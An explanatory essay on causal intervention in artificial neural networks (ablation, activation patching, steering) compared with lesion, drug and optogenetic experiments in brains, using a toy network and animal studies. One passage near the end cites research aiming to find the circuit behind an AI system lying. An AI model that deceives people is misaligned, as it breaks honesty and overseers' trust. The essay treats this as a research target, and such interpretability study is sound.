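# Causal intervention as a way to understand artificial neural networks, compared with experiments on brains

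## What does it mean to intervene on a neural network?

Causal intervention on an artificial neural network means changing something inside the network while it runs and recording what happens to the output. Researchers do this to find out how the network produces its behaviour, much as neuroscientists damage, silence or stimulate parts of a brain to find out what those parts contribute. A neuroscientist can reach only a small part of a brain at a time, and the brain keeps changing, whereas someone studying an artificial network can read every number in it, overwrite any of them, and repeat the same run exactly. Researchers disagree about whether this level of access is enough to understand a network.

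### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small calculations of the same kind. Each calculation is called a unit, or a neuron, by loose analogy with brain cells. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, but anyone who has the program can inspect them.

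An automatic training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are good. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from one input to the next.

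A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The network has six weights, each 1 or −1. On the input (5, 2), h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and y is 3. On (2, 5), h1 is 0, h2 is 3 and y is again 3. The output is always the distance between the two inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

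The language models behind today's chatbots are nearly all transformers, a design with more kinds of part. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. It begins by turning each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector then passes through the layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Barez and colleagues write a layer's work, leaving out some rescaling, as

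new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output.

So the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have added. This lets a researcher remove or replace one part's contribution without changing the other terms of the sum at that point.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones, turns the match scores into proportions, mixes the corresponding "value" vectors in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream. Later tokens never affect the activations at earlier ones. The feed-forward part of a layer, or MLP, works on each position separately. It maps the stream's vector to a much larger set of units, applies a function such as ReLU to each, and combines the results into a vector of the original size. In papers on language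 models, "neurons" usually means these units.

A single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent some property of the input or the computation. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

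### The program is the causal graph

A causal graph describes which variables determine which others, and by what function. In medicine or economics such a graph is a hypothesis, and researchers may argue over it for decades. For an artificial network it is the program itself. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out the match with the textbook definition of a structural causal model. That definition asks for variables set from outside, variables determined inside the model, and a function for each of the latter. The network's inputs are the outside variables, its activations and outputs are the inside ones, and the functions are the ones the computer runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the same translation for a small layered network and points out that it contains no randomness of its own: the same input with the same intervention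 gives the same activations and output every time. (A chatbot may well give different replies to the same question, but the chance enters when the software picks a token from the network's scores.)

The three equations of the toy network are therefore a complete causal model of it, with arrows from x1 and x2 to each hidden unit and from each hidden unit to y.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, while everything downstream runs as usual. The standard notation, do(X = x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The intervention do(h1 = 0) replaces the equation for h1 with the constant 0 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. Its effect on the output is the output with the intervention minus the output without it, for the same input. For the input (5, 2), y is 3 in the ordinary run and 0 under do(h1 = 0), so the effect is −3.

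Setting a variable to a value differs from observing that it has that value. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on by hand can infer neither. Mathematically, turning it on by hand deletes the term for how the season affects the sprinkler and keeps every other term. In the toy network, a researcher who observes h1 = 7 knows that x1 exceeds x2 by 7 and that h2 is 0. If the researcher instead sets h1 to 7 during a run on (5, 2), they learn nothing about the inputs, which are still 5 and 2, and the only other value that changes is y.

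This matters because much research on networks only observes them. The usual tool is a probe, a separate small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input (such as whether a word is a noun) from the network's activations. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) therefore classes the method as correlational, though useful for choosing where to intervene. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

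The toy network encodes which input is larger, although its output y does not depend on this. The difference h1 − h2 equals x1 − x2, so a probe can always identify the larger input from its sign. On the input (5, 2), h1 is 3 and h2 is 0. Swapping these activations makes the probe report that x2 is larger, but y is still 3. Probing alone could not have shown that the output doesn't use this information.

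### Ablation, patching and steering

Three kinds of intervention account for most of the experiments.

Ablation is an intervention meant to remove part of a network, and its counterpart in a brain is a lesion. The researcher replaces the part's activation with zero, its average, or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result.

Activation patching, which some authors call an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Millière and Buckner give an example with three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. In the second, the model gets "The capital of Germany is" and answers "Berlin". In the third, the researcher repeats the Germany prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris",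 that component held information about the country and the later computation used it.

Steering means adding to an internal activation, or scaling it, to push behaviour in a chosen direction. In a language model, the experimenter usually adds a vector. A common way to compute it is to take the average activation on prompts that bring out some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average on prompts that do not. The experimenter then adds a multiple of this difference to the residual stream while the model runs.

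All three work on the toy network. Every row below is a run on the input (5, 2).

| Intervention | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ablation: h1 set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ablation: h2 set to zero | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| patching: h1 taken from a run on (9, 2) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| steering: 2 added to h1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The patched run gives 7, which is what the network gives on (9, 2) itself. On these two inputs h1 carries the whole answer.

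The same arithmetic applies to networks with less tidy numbers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs. On the input (0, 1), its hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting the first unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true".

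In the third row of the table, ablating h2 leaves y unchanged because the activation of h2 on (5, 2) is already zero. On (2, 5), the same ablation lowers y from 3 to 0. An ablation measures the effect of removing one part on one input, or the average effect over a set of inputs, and the average is only as informative as the set. Over the pair (5, 2) and (2, 5), removing h2 lowers y by 1.5 on average. Over ten thousand inputs that all have x1 larger than x2, it has no effect, and the size of the sample would make the wrong conclusion that h2 is useless more convincing. The choice of inputs therefore determines whether h2, which is half the hidden layer, seems to matter. Asiaee proposes that every reported score should state which population of inputs, and which population of interventions, it averages over.

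### The argument from full access

These facts make a strong case for optimism. Experimenters intervene on a brain to work out its causal graph, but an artificial network's causal graph is already known, because it is the program, including every weight. We can set any variable in it to any value and compute the rest of the run. So every question of the form "what would the output have been if this part had had that value?" has a definite answer that a computer can find. If explaining something causally means being able to answer such questions, as one influential philosophical account holds, then we can find every causal fact about the network.

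McGrath and colleagues describe their situation as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because they know the causal model with complete certainty, can read all the variables at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that different groups can study the same network and build on one another's findings. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat the unusually high standard to which explanations can be tested as the most important advantage. A failed prediction cannot be blamed on noise or unmeasured variables, the usual excuses, and if a claim about the network's structure is wrong, some experiment can expose it.

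The full list of weights, together with the rules for running the network, already meets the description, but nobody finds it an explanation. It is a perfect causal model, which we can use to answer every "what if" question about the network without error.

Even the optimists concede that knowing every detail of a network does not by itself explain what it does. McGrath and colleagues note that the parameters have no obvious meaning. Geiger and colleagues grant that in one sense all the low-level causal facts about a network are known from the start, but that these facts "fail to instill understanding". Millière and Buckner judge that the whole model, written out as one enormous mathematical function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a particular case.

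In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them and run any experiment they like, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They suggest that we lack a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found such rules for Go. Networks that classify the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test, did not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken ones were unreadable. Much of what a capable network has learned is miscellaneous facts about the world, such as that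 balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any short description could contain all this.

That last step is a conjecture, and researchers have built many new tools since 2019. But there is still a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and Barez and colleagues begin their 2026 survey from that gap.

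The toy network is easy to explain in one sentence: one unit measures how far x1 is ahead, the other measures how far x2 is ahead, and the output adds them. That explanation appears nowhere in the list of six weights, so someone had to think of it. A defender of full access can fairly reply that access was only meant to let us test an explanation by intervening on the network once someone has proposed one. Geiger and colleagues take roughly this approach. They look for a simple algorithm that is a faithful simplification of the network and use interventions to test the match. The claim that we can test proposed explanations is more modest than the claim that every causal fact is within reach, and it leaves open whether a large network has any short, true description to find.

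### Which parts, what they do, and what happens next

Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish three goals: finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, describing what those parts do, and predicting how the network will behave on new inputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the others, even in a network with two hidden units.

Zeroing h1 on (5, 2) shows that h1 matters there, but not what it computes. The result would be the same if h1 always output 3, subtracted 2 from x1, or measured how far x1 exceeds x2. Recording h1 on (9, 2), where it is 7, rules out the constant, and recording it on (9, 4), where it is 5, rules out subtracting 2. The same problem arises in large models, with far more possible explanations. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a layer or component with a strong effect on some behaviour does not reveal how the model computes it, and that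 the component may be a small piece of the mechanism. They add that a steering vector that reliably changes behaviour is evidence of causal influence, but it may act on several features at once or work by a route that the model does not ordinarily take.

Predictions can fail even after a careful study of a network's parts. Suppose a researcher tests the toy network only on inputs where x1 is larger than x2, finds that h2 never matters, and describes the network as h1 alone. This description is correct for every input tested, but for (2, 5) it predicts 0, while the network gives 3. Such failures matter most to people who want assurances about how a model will behave in untested situations.

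A person can also predict a network's outputs without knowing anything about its parts. Someone who had never heard of h1 or h2 could guess from a few dozen inputs and outputs that the toy network returns the distance between two numbers, and then correctly predict its output for every other input.

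## Which limits of brain experiments disappear in an artificial network?

Setting h1 to zero in the toy network changes only h1 and whatever depends on it. No experiment on a brain is that precise. For about two hundred years, researchers have worked out what parts of the brain do by damaging them in animals or by examining people after a stroke or injury. Much of their skill lies in knowing what else each method disturbs.

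### How neuroscientists intervene

Researchers who study patients with brain lesions can't choose where the damage occurs. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, point out that stroke damage follows the blood supply, so it almost never matches the borders of the area a researcher wants to study, and some areas are rarely damaged. Stroke patients tend to be old and may have other illnesses. Researchers usually see them days or even years after the stroke, when the brain may already have reorganised.

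In animals, a surgeon can choose which brain region to damage. The oldest technique sucks out the tissue, along with any nerve fibres that merely pass through it. A toxin such as ibotenic acid, which overstimulates neurons until they die, spares those fibres, but it is hard to tell how far the toxin has spread. Damage to passing fibres misled researchers about the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Monkeys that lost it to suction had trouble relearning which object brought a reward after the experimenter switched the objects, but monkeys that lost it to the toxin did not. A further experiment used suction on a small strip to cut the passing fibres, and the impairment returned. Monkeys that lost the region by either method failed a different test, which was to value a food less after eating their fill of it, so the region is needed for that but not for relearning the switched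 rewards.

Other methods have temporary effects. Muscimol, a drug that imitates one of the brain's own inhibitory signals, silences a small region, and a loop of cold fluid on the brain's surface silences a larger one. Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery because a coil against the scalp induces currents in the cortex beneath. Depending on the settings, it can raise or lower activity, but nobody is quite sure how it works. Its results don't always match those from lesions. For example, damage to the frontal eye fields, which help direct the gaze, makes patients worse at suppressing eye movements, yet disrupting the same area with magnetic stimulation improved this ability.

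Microstimulation makes neurons fire by passing current through a fine electrode. Stimulating the frontal eye fields, or a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus, makes the eyes jump almost at once, so activity there can cause the movement. But the current reaches whatever cells and fibres lie near the tip, and it may make them fire in patterns they never produce on their own.

Optogenetics is the most selective method. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons, and light of the right colour then switches those neurons on or off within milliseconds. Researchers can restrict the protein to one type of cell. But the light also changes the activity of neurons outside the target, and according to Watkins de Jong (2023), few experimenters record beyond the spot they illuminate.

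The durations below are those that Bell and Bultitude give, except for microstimulation.

| Method | Duration | Under control | Not under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| stroke or injury | permanent | nothing | place, size, the patient's history |
| surgical removal | permanent | place, size, date | passing fibres, later reorganisation |
| toxin | permanent | place, date | exact spread, later reorganisation |
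| drug | minutes to hours | place, rough timing | exact spread, traces up to a day later |
| cooling | hours | degree of cooling | cell type, passing fibres |
| magnetic stimulation | milliseconds to minutes | timing, strength | exact spot; deep areas are out of reach |
| microstimulation | while current flows | place, timing, strength | which nearby cells respond |
| optogenetics | milliseconds to hours | cell type, place, timing | share of cells that take up the gene |

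### A song that comes back

Silencing a brain region for an hour and destroying it permanently can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether a behaviour needs it, even though the two should agree. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found such a case in zebra finches, whose males learn a fixed song when young. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the song's timing.

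When the experimenters destroyed Nif in both hemispheres in five birds, the birds were silent at first but sang much as before on the second day. When they silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babble of a young bird that has barely begun to learn. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, did not disrupt the song, so the effect was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

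A standard explanation for such a conflict is that the region matters, but the brain compensates after a lesion. Bell and Bultitude explain a result in monkeys this way. Permanently losing either the frontal eye fields or the superior colliculus affects eye movements only temporarily. But when researchers numbed the colliculus, stimulating the frontal eye fields failed to move the eyes in about half of cases. On this view, the surviving route needs time to take over.

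Otchy and colleagues' choice of birdsong let them rule out relearning through practice, because their birds did not sing between the operation and the recovery. Each bird recovered its own song. To see what happened in the silent interval, the experimenters destroyed Nif on one side with electric current while recording from HVC on the same side. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds. In those four, HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after little more than an hour on average. Some of these first songs were badly degraded, and even during the recognisable ones the activity in HVC looked nothing like the old pattern. By the second day the song was reliably back, and by the third the HVC pattern differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in recordings. HVC changed more in birds that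 had lost more of Nif, so the shock itself is an unlikely cause.

So HVC had stored the song throughout, and losing Nif's input had temporarily stopped it from working. Otchy and colleagues call such an input permissive, meaning that the downstream circuit needs it to work but gets no essential information from it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. The researchers suggest that HVC's neurons recovered by adjusting their own excitability. A simulated chain of neurons that did this recovered in much the same way, which shows only that the mechanism is possible.

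The details rest on only four birds with one-sided lesions, but temporary silencing and permanent lesions also gave conflicting results in rats. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol severely impaired the performance of all five animals tested, although rats with larger, permanent lesions there had performed normally when tested five to ten days later. In the one rat that underwent both, the drug ruined its timing but the later lesion had no effect on it.

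*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reported that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised. He thinks the brain works on several time scales and any one manipulation may show only part of the picture. That is fair, but many studies silence a region, see a behaviour fail, and credit the region with the behaviour on that evidence alone.

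### Two hemispheres that back each other up

Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake, in which a region that contributes to a behavior seems not to matter. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied how mice hold a planned movement in memory. *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the task in which a mouse feels with its whiskers whether a pole stands forward or back, waits 1.7 seconds, and licks left or right for water. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick.

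Li and colleagues used light to briefly silence these neurons on one side of the brain. The activity returned when the silencing stopped, and the mice still chose correctly. Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), the institute's own account of the work, explains that this was puzzling because activity in the models of the time picked up where it had left off and then ran late. In the mice, it caught up to where it would have been without the interruption, so something must have supplied the missing information.

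The other hemisphere was the likely source of the recovery. When the experimenters silenced both sides at once, the activity that distinguished left from right did not recover, and the mice did badly. Next they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Each side could still hold a plan on its own, but a silenced side no longer recovered. Li and colleagues inferred that the two sides are partly redundant modules, each able to keep the plan alone and to correct the other.

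If the experimenters had silenced only one side, this piece of cortex would have seemed dispensable, and if they had only silenced both sides together, they would have seen no sign of a backup. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present the study as a model for research on artificial networks, because comparing the interventions revealed how the parts depend on each other.

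Chen and colleagues later recorded from both hemispheres of mice while silencing one. In some mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere erased the plan on the right, but silencing the right barely affected the left. This imbalance reversed in another group trained with the pole on the left side of the face instead of the right. "Two redundant modules" therefore describes only some mice after some kinds of training, and a laboratory with only a few animals could easily have published a different account.

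### What full access removes

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who admits to knowing little neuroscience, lists six advantages of artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Four of them are forms of the access already described: complete recording, known weights, unrestricted editing and a network that everyone can share. A wiring map of a brain, by contrast, doesn't show how strong a connection is or even whether it excites or inhibits. By 2021, researchers had ablated units in an image-generating network to remove trees from its pictures. They had also edited a game-playing program so that it could no longer detect one kind of enemy but kept its other skills. Researchers can also study the same individual unit, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that Olah and his colleagues all know as a car detector.

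The two remaining advantages are weaker for language models. Networks like InceptionV1 reuse the same weights across an image, so InceptionV1's early layers have only about 1,000 distinct units, which researchers can examine one by one. The first visual area of the human cortex has some 150 million neurons. Language models reuse weights across positions in a text, but they still have far too many units to examine individually. Olah also recommends feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the input until a chosen unit responds strongly. Anything that appears in the picture is there because it raised the unit's activation. Hu and colleagues caution that such pictures can look convincing but have little to do with the computation they are meant to explain.

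In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) wants neuroscientists to use these advantages to check their own methods. An analysis of brain recordings nearly always yields some interpretation, but the best experiment for testing it is often impossible. In an artificial network, a researcher can apply the same analysis, derive a hypothesis and test it right away. Lindsay prefers trained networks to the microprocessor others had used for this purpose because they have more in common with brains. No one knows beforehand how a trained network works, so researchers also cannot credit a method with finding an answer they already had in mind.

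In artificial networks, a unit's strong preference for one stimulus turned out to matter far less for performance than expected, and sometimes went with worse performance. Neuroscientists had long assumed that a cell with such a preference must be important for processing that stimulus. Artificial networks can stay puzzling even with complete data, so Lindsay concludes that in neuroscience too "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". Lindsay answers the objection that these networks may have no simple description by saying that there should at least be one shorter than the full list of weights and activations, and that if there isn't, neuroscientists should worry about brains too.

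Nearly everything in the last column of the table disappears in an artificial network. An ablation does not spread, and it cuts no passing fibres because connections that bypass the ablated part stay intact. Running the program again without the ablation restores the original network, with no scarring, recovery or drift. Differences between individuals also disappear if everyone studies the same network, though two networks from separate training runs can differ, as Chen's mice did.

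All this requires access to the network's internals. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that made them. Researchers elsewhere can often study only how those systems behave, like psychologists before there were tools for looking at the brain.

### What it leaves in place

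The trouble with Nif has nothing to do with imprecise tools. Suppose the toy network gets a third hidden unit, h3, whose activation is always 10, and that the output becomes

y = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 10).

The network still computes the distance. On (5, 2), y is 3 + 0 + 10 − 10 = 3. Under do(h3 = 0), the sum is −7, so y is 0, as it is for every other pair of inputs no more than 10 apart. The intervention is exact, and its effect is as large as that of removing h1. Yet h3 carries no information about the inputs. It is permissive in the sense of Otchy and colleagues, and crediting it with measuring distance would be the mistake they warn against.

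Access to the network makes the mistake easier to catch. Checking h3 on a few inputs shows that it never varies, while the songbird experiment needed electrodes and several days. But the network lacks one clue that the neuroscientists had. In the birds, the lesion and the drug had different effects because HVC had time to readjust after the lesion. In a network with fixed weights, every ablation is like the drug because nothing downstream readjusts over the following days, though other parts of a language model sometimes compensate within the same run.

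Redundancy is also still a problem in artificial networks. Li and colleagues had two obvious candidates for parts that back each other up, the left and right sides of the brain. In a language model, any of thousands of components might back up any other, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time may wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a part of the network, which could be a unit, a feature, an attention head or a pattern across many units. Hu and colleagues advise treating that decision as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method works.

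The choice of which behaviour to test matters just as much. Adult finches can sing their song without Nif, but young finches need its signals to learn a song by imitation. Rats likewise need the motor cortex to learn the lever task, but not to perform it later. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think interpretability research has neglected this side of the work. In their example, researchers looking for the circuit behind deception would first have to define what lying is for an AI system and determine under what conditions the system lies.

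### How close biology has come

The gap in access between brains and artificial networks is narrowing, at least for small animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly 40 years, but, as He and colleagues note, the diagram did not explain the worm's behaviour. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore measured directly how the neurons affect one another. They held 113 worms still, used light to activate one neuron at a time, roughly every 30 seconds, and recorded how the others responded. They obtained measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

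Of these pairs, 1,310 (6%) passed a strict statistical test for a functional connection, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other by some route. For many of the rest, the data were inconclusive. The same stimulation could produce a response on one occasion and none on the next, and the direction of the response could also change. A simulation built from the wiring diagram predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average. Fitting the connection strengths to the data improved the predictions, but they still matched the measurements poorly. Part of the reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to other cells without any wired connection. The match was somewhat better in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling.

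Another problem is that the blue light researchers commonly use to image activity also activates a popular light-sensitive protein, at about 35% of its peak current, according to *TWISP*, the paper on the worm strain used for the atlas. That strain instead carries a protein that responds to purple light.

The wiring has proved more informative in fruit flies, which have far more neurons. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain, using the wiring diagram and predictions of which neurons excite and which inhibit. The model had only one free parameter. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons triggered firing in the neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis for feeding. When they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

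They then silenced 200 sugar-responsive neurons one by one in the simulation and compared the results with earlier experiments on living flies. Those experiments had identified five cell types needed for feeding. In the simulation, silencing three of the five lowered the motor neuron's firing by more than 20%, and silencing a fourth had a smaller effect. Silencing had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal can reach the muscle by more than one route.

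The simulation did better at predicting the effects of activation. It predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would trigger extension of the proboscis, and 10 of them did when the researchers activated them with light in real flies. Four of the other 95 did too. The simulation was therefore right about 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have been right about 87%, since only 14 types triggered extension. Its success on 10 of 11 positive predictions is better evidence of its accuracy. It missed some effects because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so it cannot show what happens when one neuron stops inhibiting another.

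Some neuroscientists have proposed estimating the fly's "effectome", a model of how strongly each neuron affects every other. They would stimulate neurons at random with light and use the wiring diagram to narrow down which effects are possible. In an artificial network, the weights already specify how strongly neurons affect each other.

*Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), reports that by September 2026 there were maps of the central nervous system for larval and adult flies, including maps from both sexes, and one of the larval zebrafish. It stresses that the number of synapses between two neurons does not give the strength of their connection, and that a map shows one animal at one moment. A mouse has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 850,000 times as many.

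### Parts that nature supplies

Brains are easier to study in one respect, because they come with visible regions, two separable hemispheres, and types of cell that differ in shape, chemistry and genes. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how researchers sorted some 10,000 neurons of the fly's visual system into a few hundred types. Such types can suggest what a circuit does. For example, biologists knew of two kinds of a visual neuron called Dm3 until the wiring revealed a third. The fibres of the three kinds run along the axes of the eye's hexagonal grid, so researchers predicted that the circuit handles shapes and edges, and recordings in living flies confirmed this. Genetic tools also let experimenters silence or activate many of these types without manipulating the cells around them.

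A transformer's designers chose its layers and attention heads so that the model would train and run well, and training can spread one function over many of them or pack several into one. Researchers extract features instead, but Hu and colleagues point out that the same activity can be divided up in other ways. Biologists can find the neuron called AVA in one worm after another, but when someone trains the same artificial network twice from different random weights, a unit in the first copy may have no counterpart in the second.

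## What does removing a part show?

If removing a part makes a behaviour fail, the part was necessary for that behaviour, but only on the inputs tested, with whatever replaced the part, and with everything else left in place. In the last version of the toy network, h3 is necessary for the right answer on (5, 2), even though it always outputs 10 and so carries no information about the inputs.

A part is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other parts under study. In the original two-unit network, h1 is sufficient on (5, 2), since y is still 3 with h2 removed. A sufficient part provides one way to produce the behaviour, and there may be others. Suppose an output Y is 1 whenever A or B is 1. Then A and B are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. If Y is 1 only when both A and B are 1, each is necessary but not sufficient.

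A single lesion that ruins reading but spares speech is hard to interpret, because reading may only be more fragile. Neuroscientists therefore look for a second lesion with the opposite effect, and call the pair a double dissociation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes the usual inference, which is that if losing region i impairs behaviour X but not Y, and losing region j impairs Y but not X, then i contributes to X, j contributes to Y, and the two contributions are independent. The toy network shows a double dissociation, since it fails without h1 when x1 is larger and without h2 when x2 is larger, and the two units do have separate functions.

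### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The same inference fails badly on the microprocessor that Lindsay passed over as a test case. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip from its single transistors up to the instructions it carries out, so anyone can check the conclusions drawn from an experiment against how the chip actually works.

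Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped every game, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Someone who finds a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong might be tempted to call it the Donkey Kong transistor, especially since it forms a double dissociation with one that stops only Space Invaders.

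Yet no transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as the adders that sum two binary digits, and these circuits are available to every program. One game may fail because it needs an operation that the other two don't use, and a fourth game that used the operation would fail as well. The lesion shows only that Donkey Kong needs the transistor.

We learn no more about the jobs of the 1,560 transistors whose removal stops everything. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a roughly similar case in language models, where removing a small set of "critical" units makes a model fail every task tested, while removing any one of them does very little. The paper concludes that these units control core language processing. That may be right, but we would also expect total failure from removing something like h3, which the rest of the network merely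 relies on.

Jonas and Kording think a better choice of behaviour would have helped. If the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step, the lesions might have picked out the transistors that perform it, but a whole game uses nearly everything the chip can do. They add that isolating one function is extremely difficult or impossible in a brain, since even simple laboratory tasks involve perception, attention and movement.

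### Preferring a stimulus and mattering for it

The choice of behaviour also bears on Lindsay's point that a unit's strong preference for one kind of input matters less than expected. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity by comparing its average activation on its favourite class, μmax, with its average on all the others, μrest:

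selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest).

A unit that averages 9 on photographs of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

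Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got the same result for overall accuracy but a different one for single classes. They studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes changes the overall average by about 0.06 points, so it is hard to see in the average. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Across the network, the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most.

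So overall accuracy was the wrong measure for deciding what these units do, much as whether the game started was the wrong measure for the transistors. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, asks what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity does not. Zhou and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted both the overall loss of accuracy and the largest loss in any single class.

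Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units at all, because it removes a unit only after the rest of the network has developed alongside it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity across all units. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only 2%. In another network, trained on a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity always reduced accuracy. Image classifiers can evidently be trained to do without selective units, but the bed unit still matters for bedrooms in a network that has one.

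The evidence from language models is similarly mixed. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranked units by their average activation. The ranking hardly changed with the number of example texts, but removing the lowest-ranked units, supposedly the least important, ruined the models' predictions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), by contrast, removed units that distinguish the senses of ambiguous words such as "match". In models of up to 345 million parameters, this changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing comparable units did. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute effects were small in all the models.

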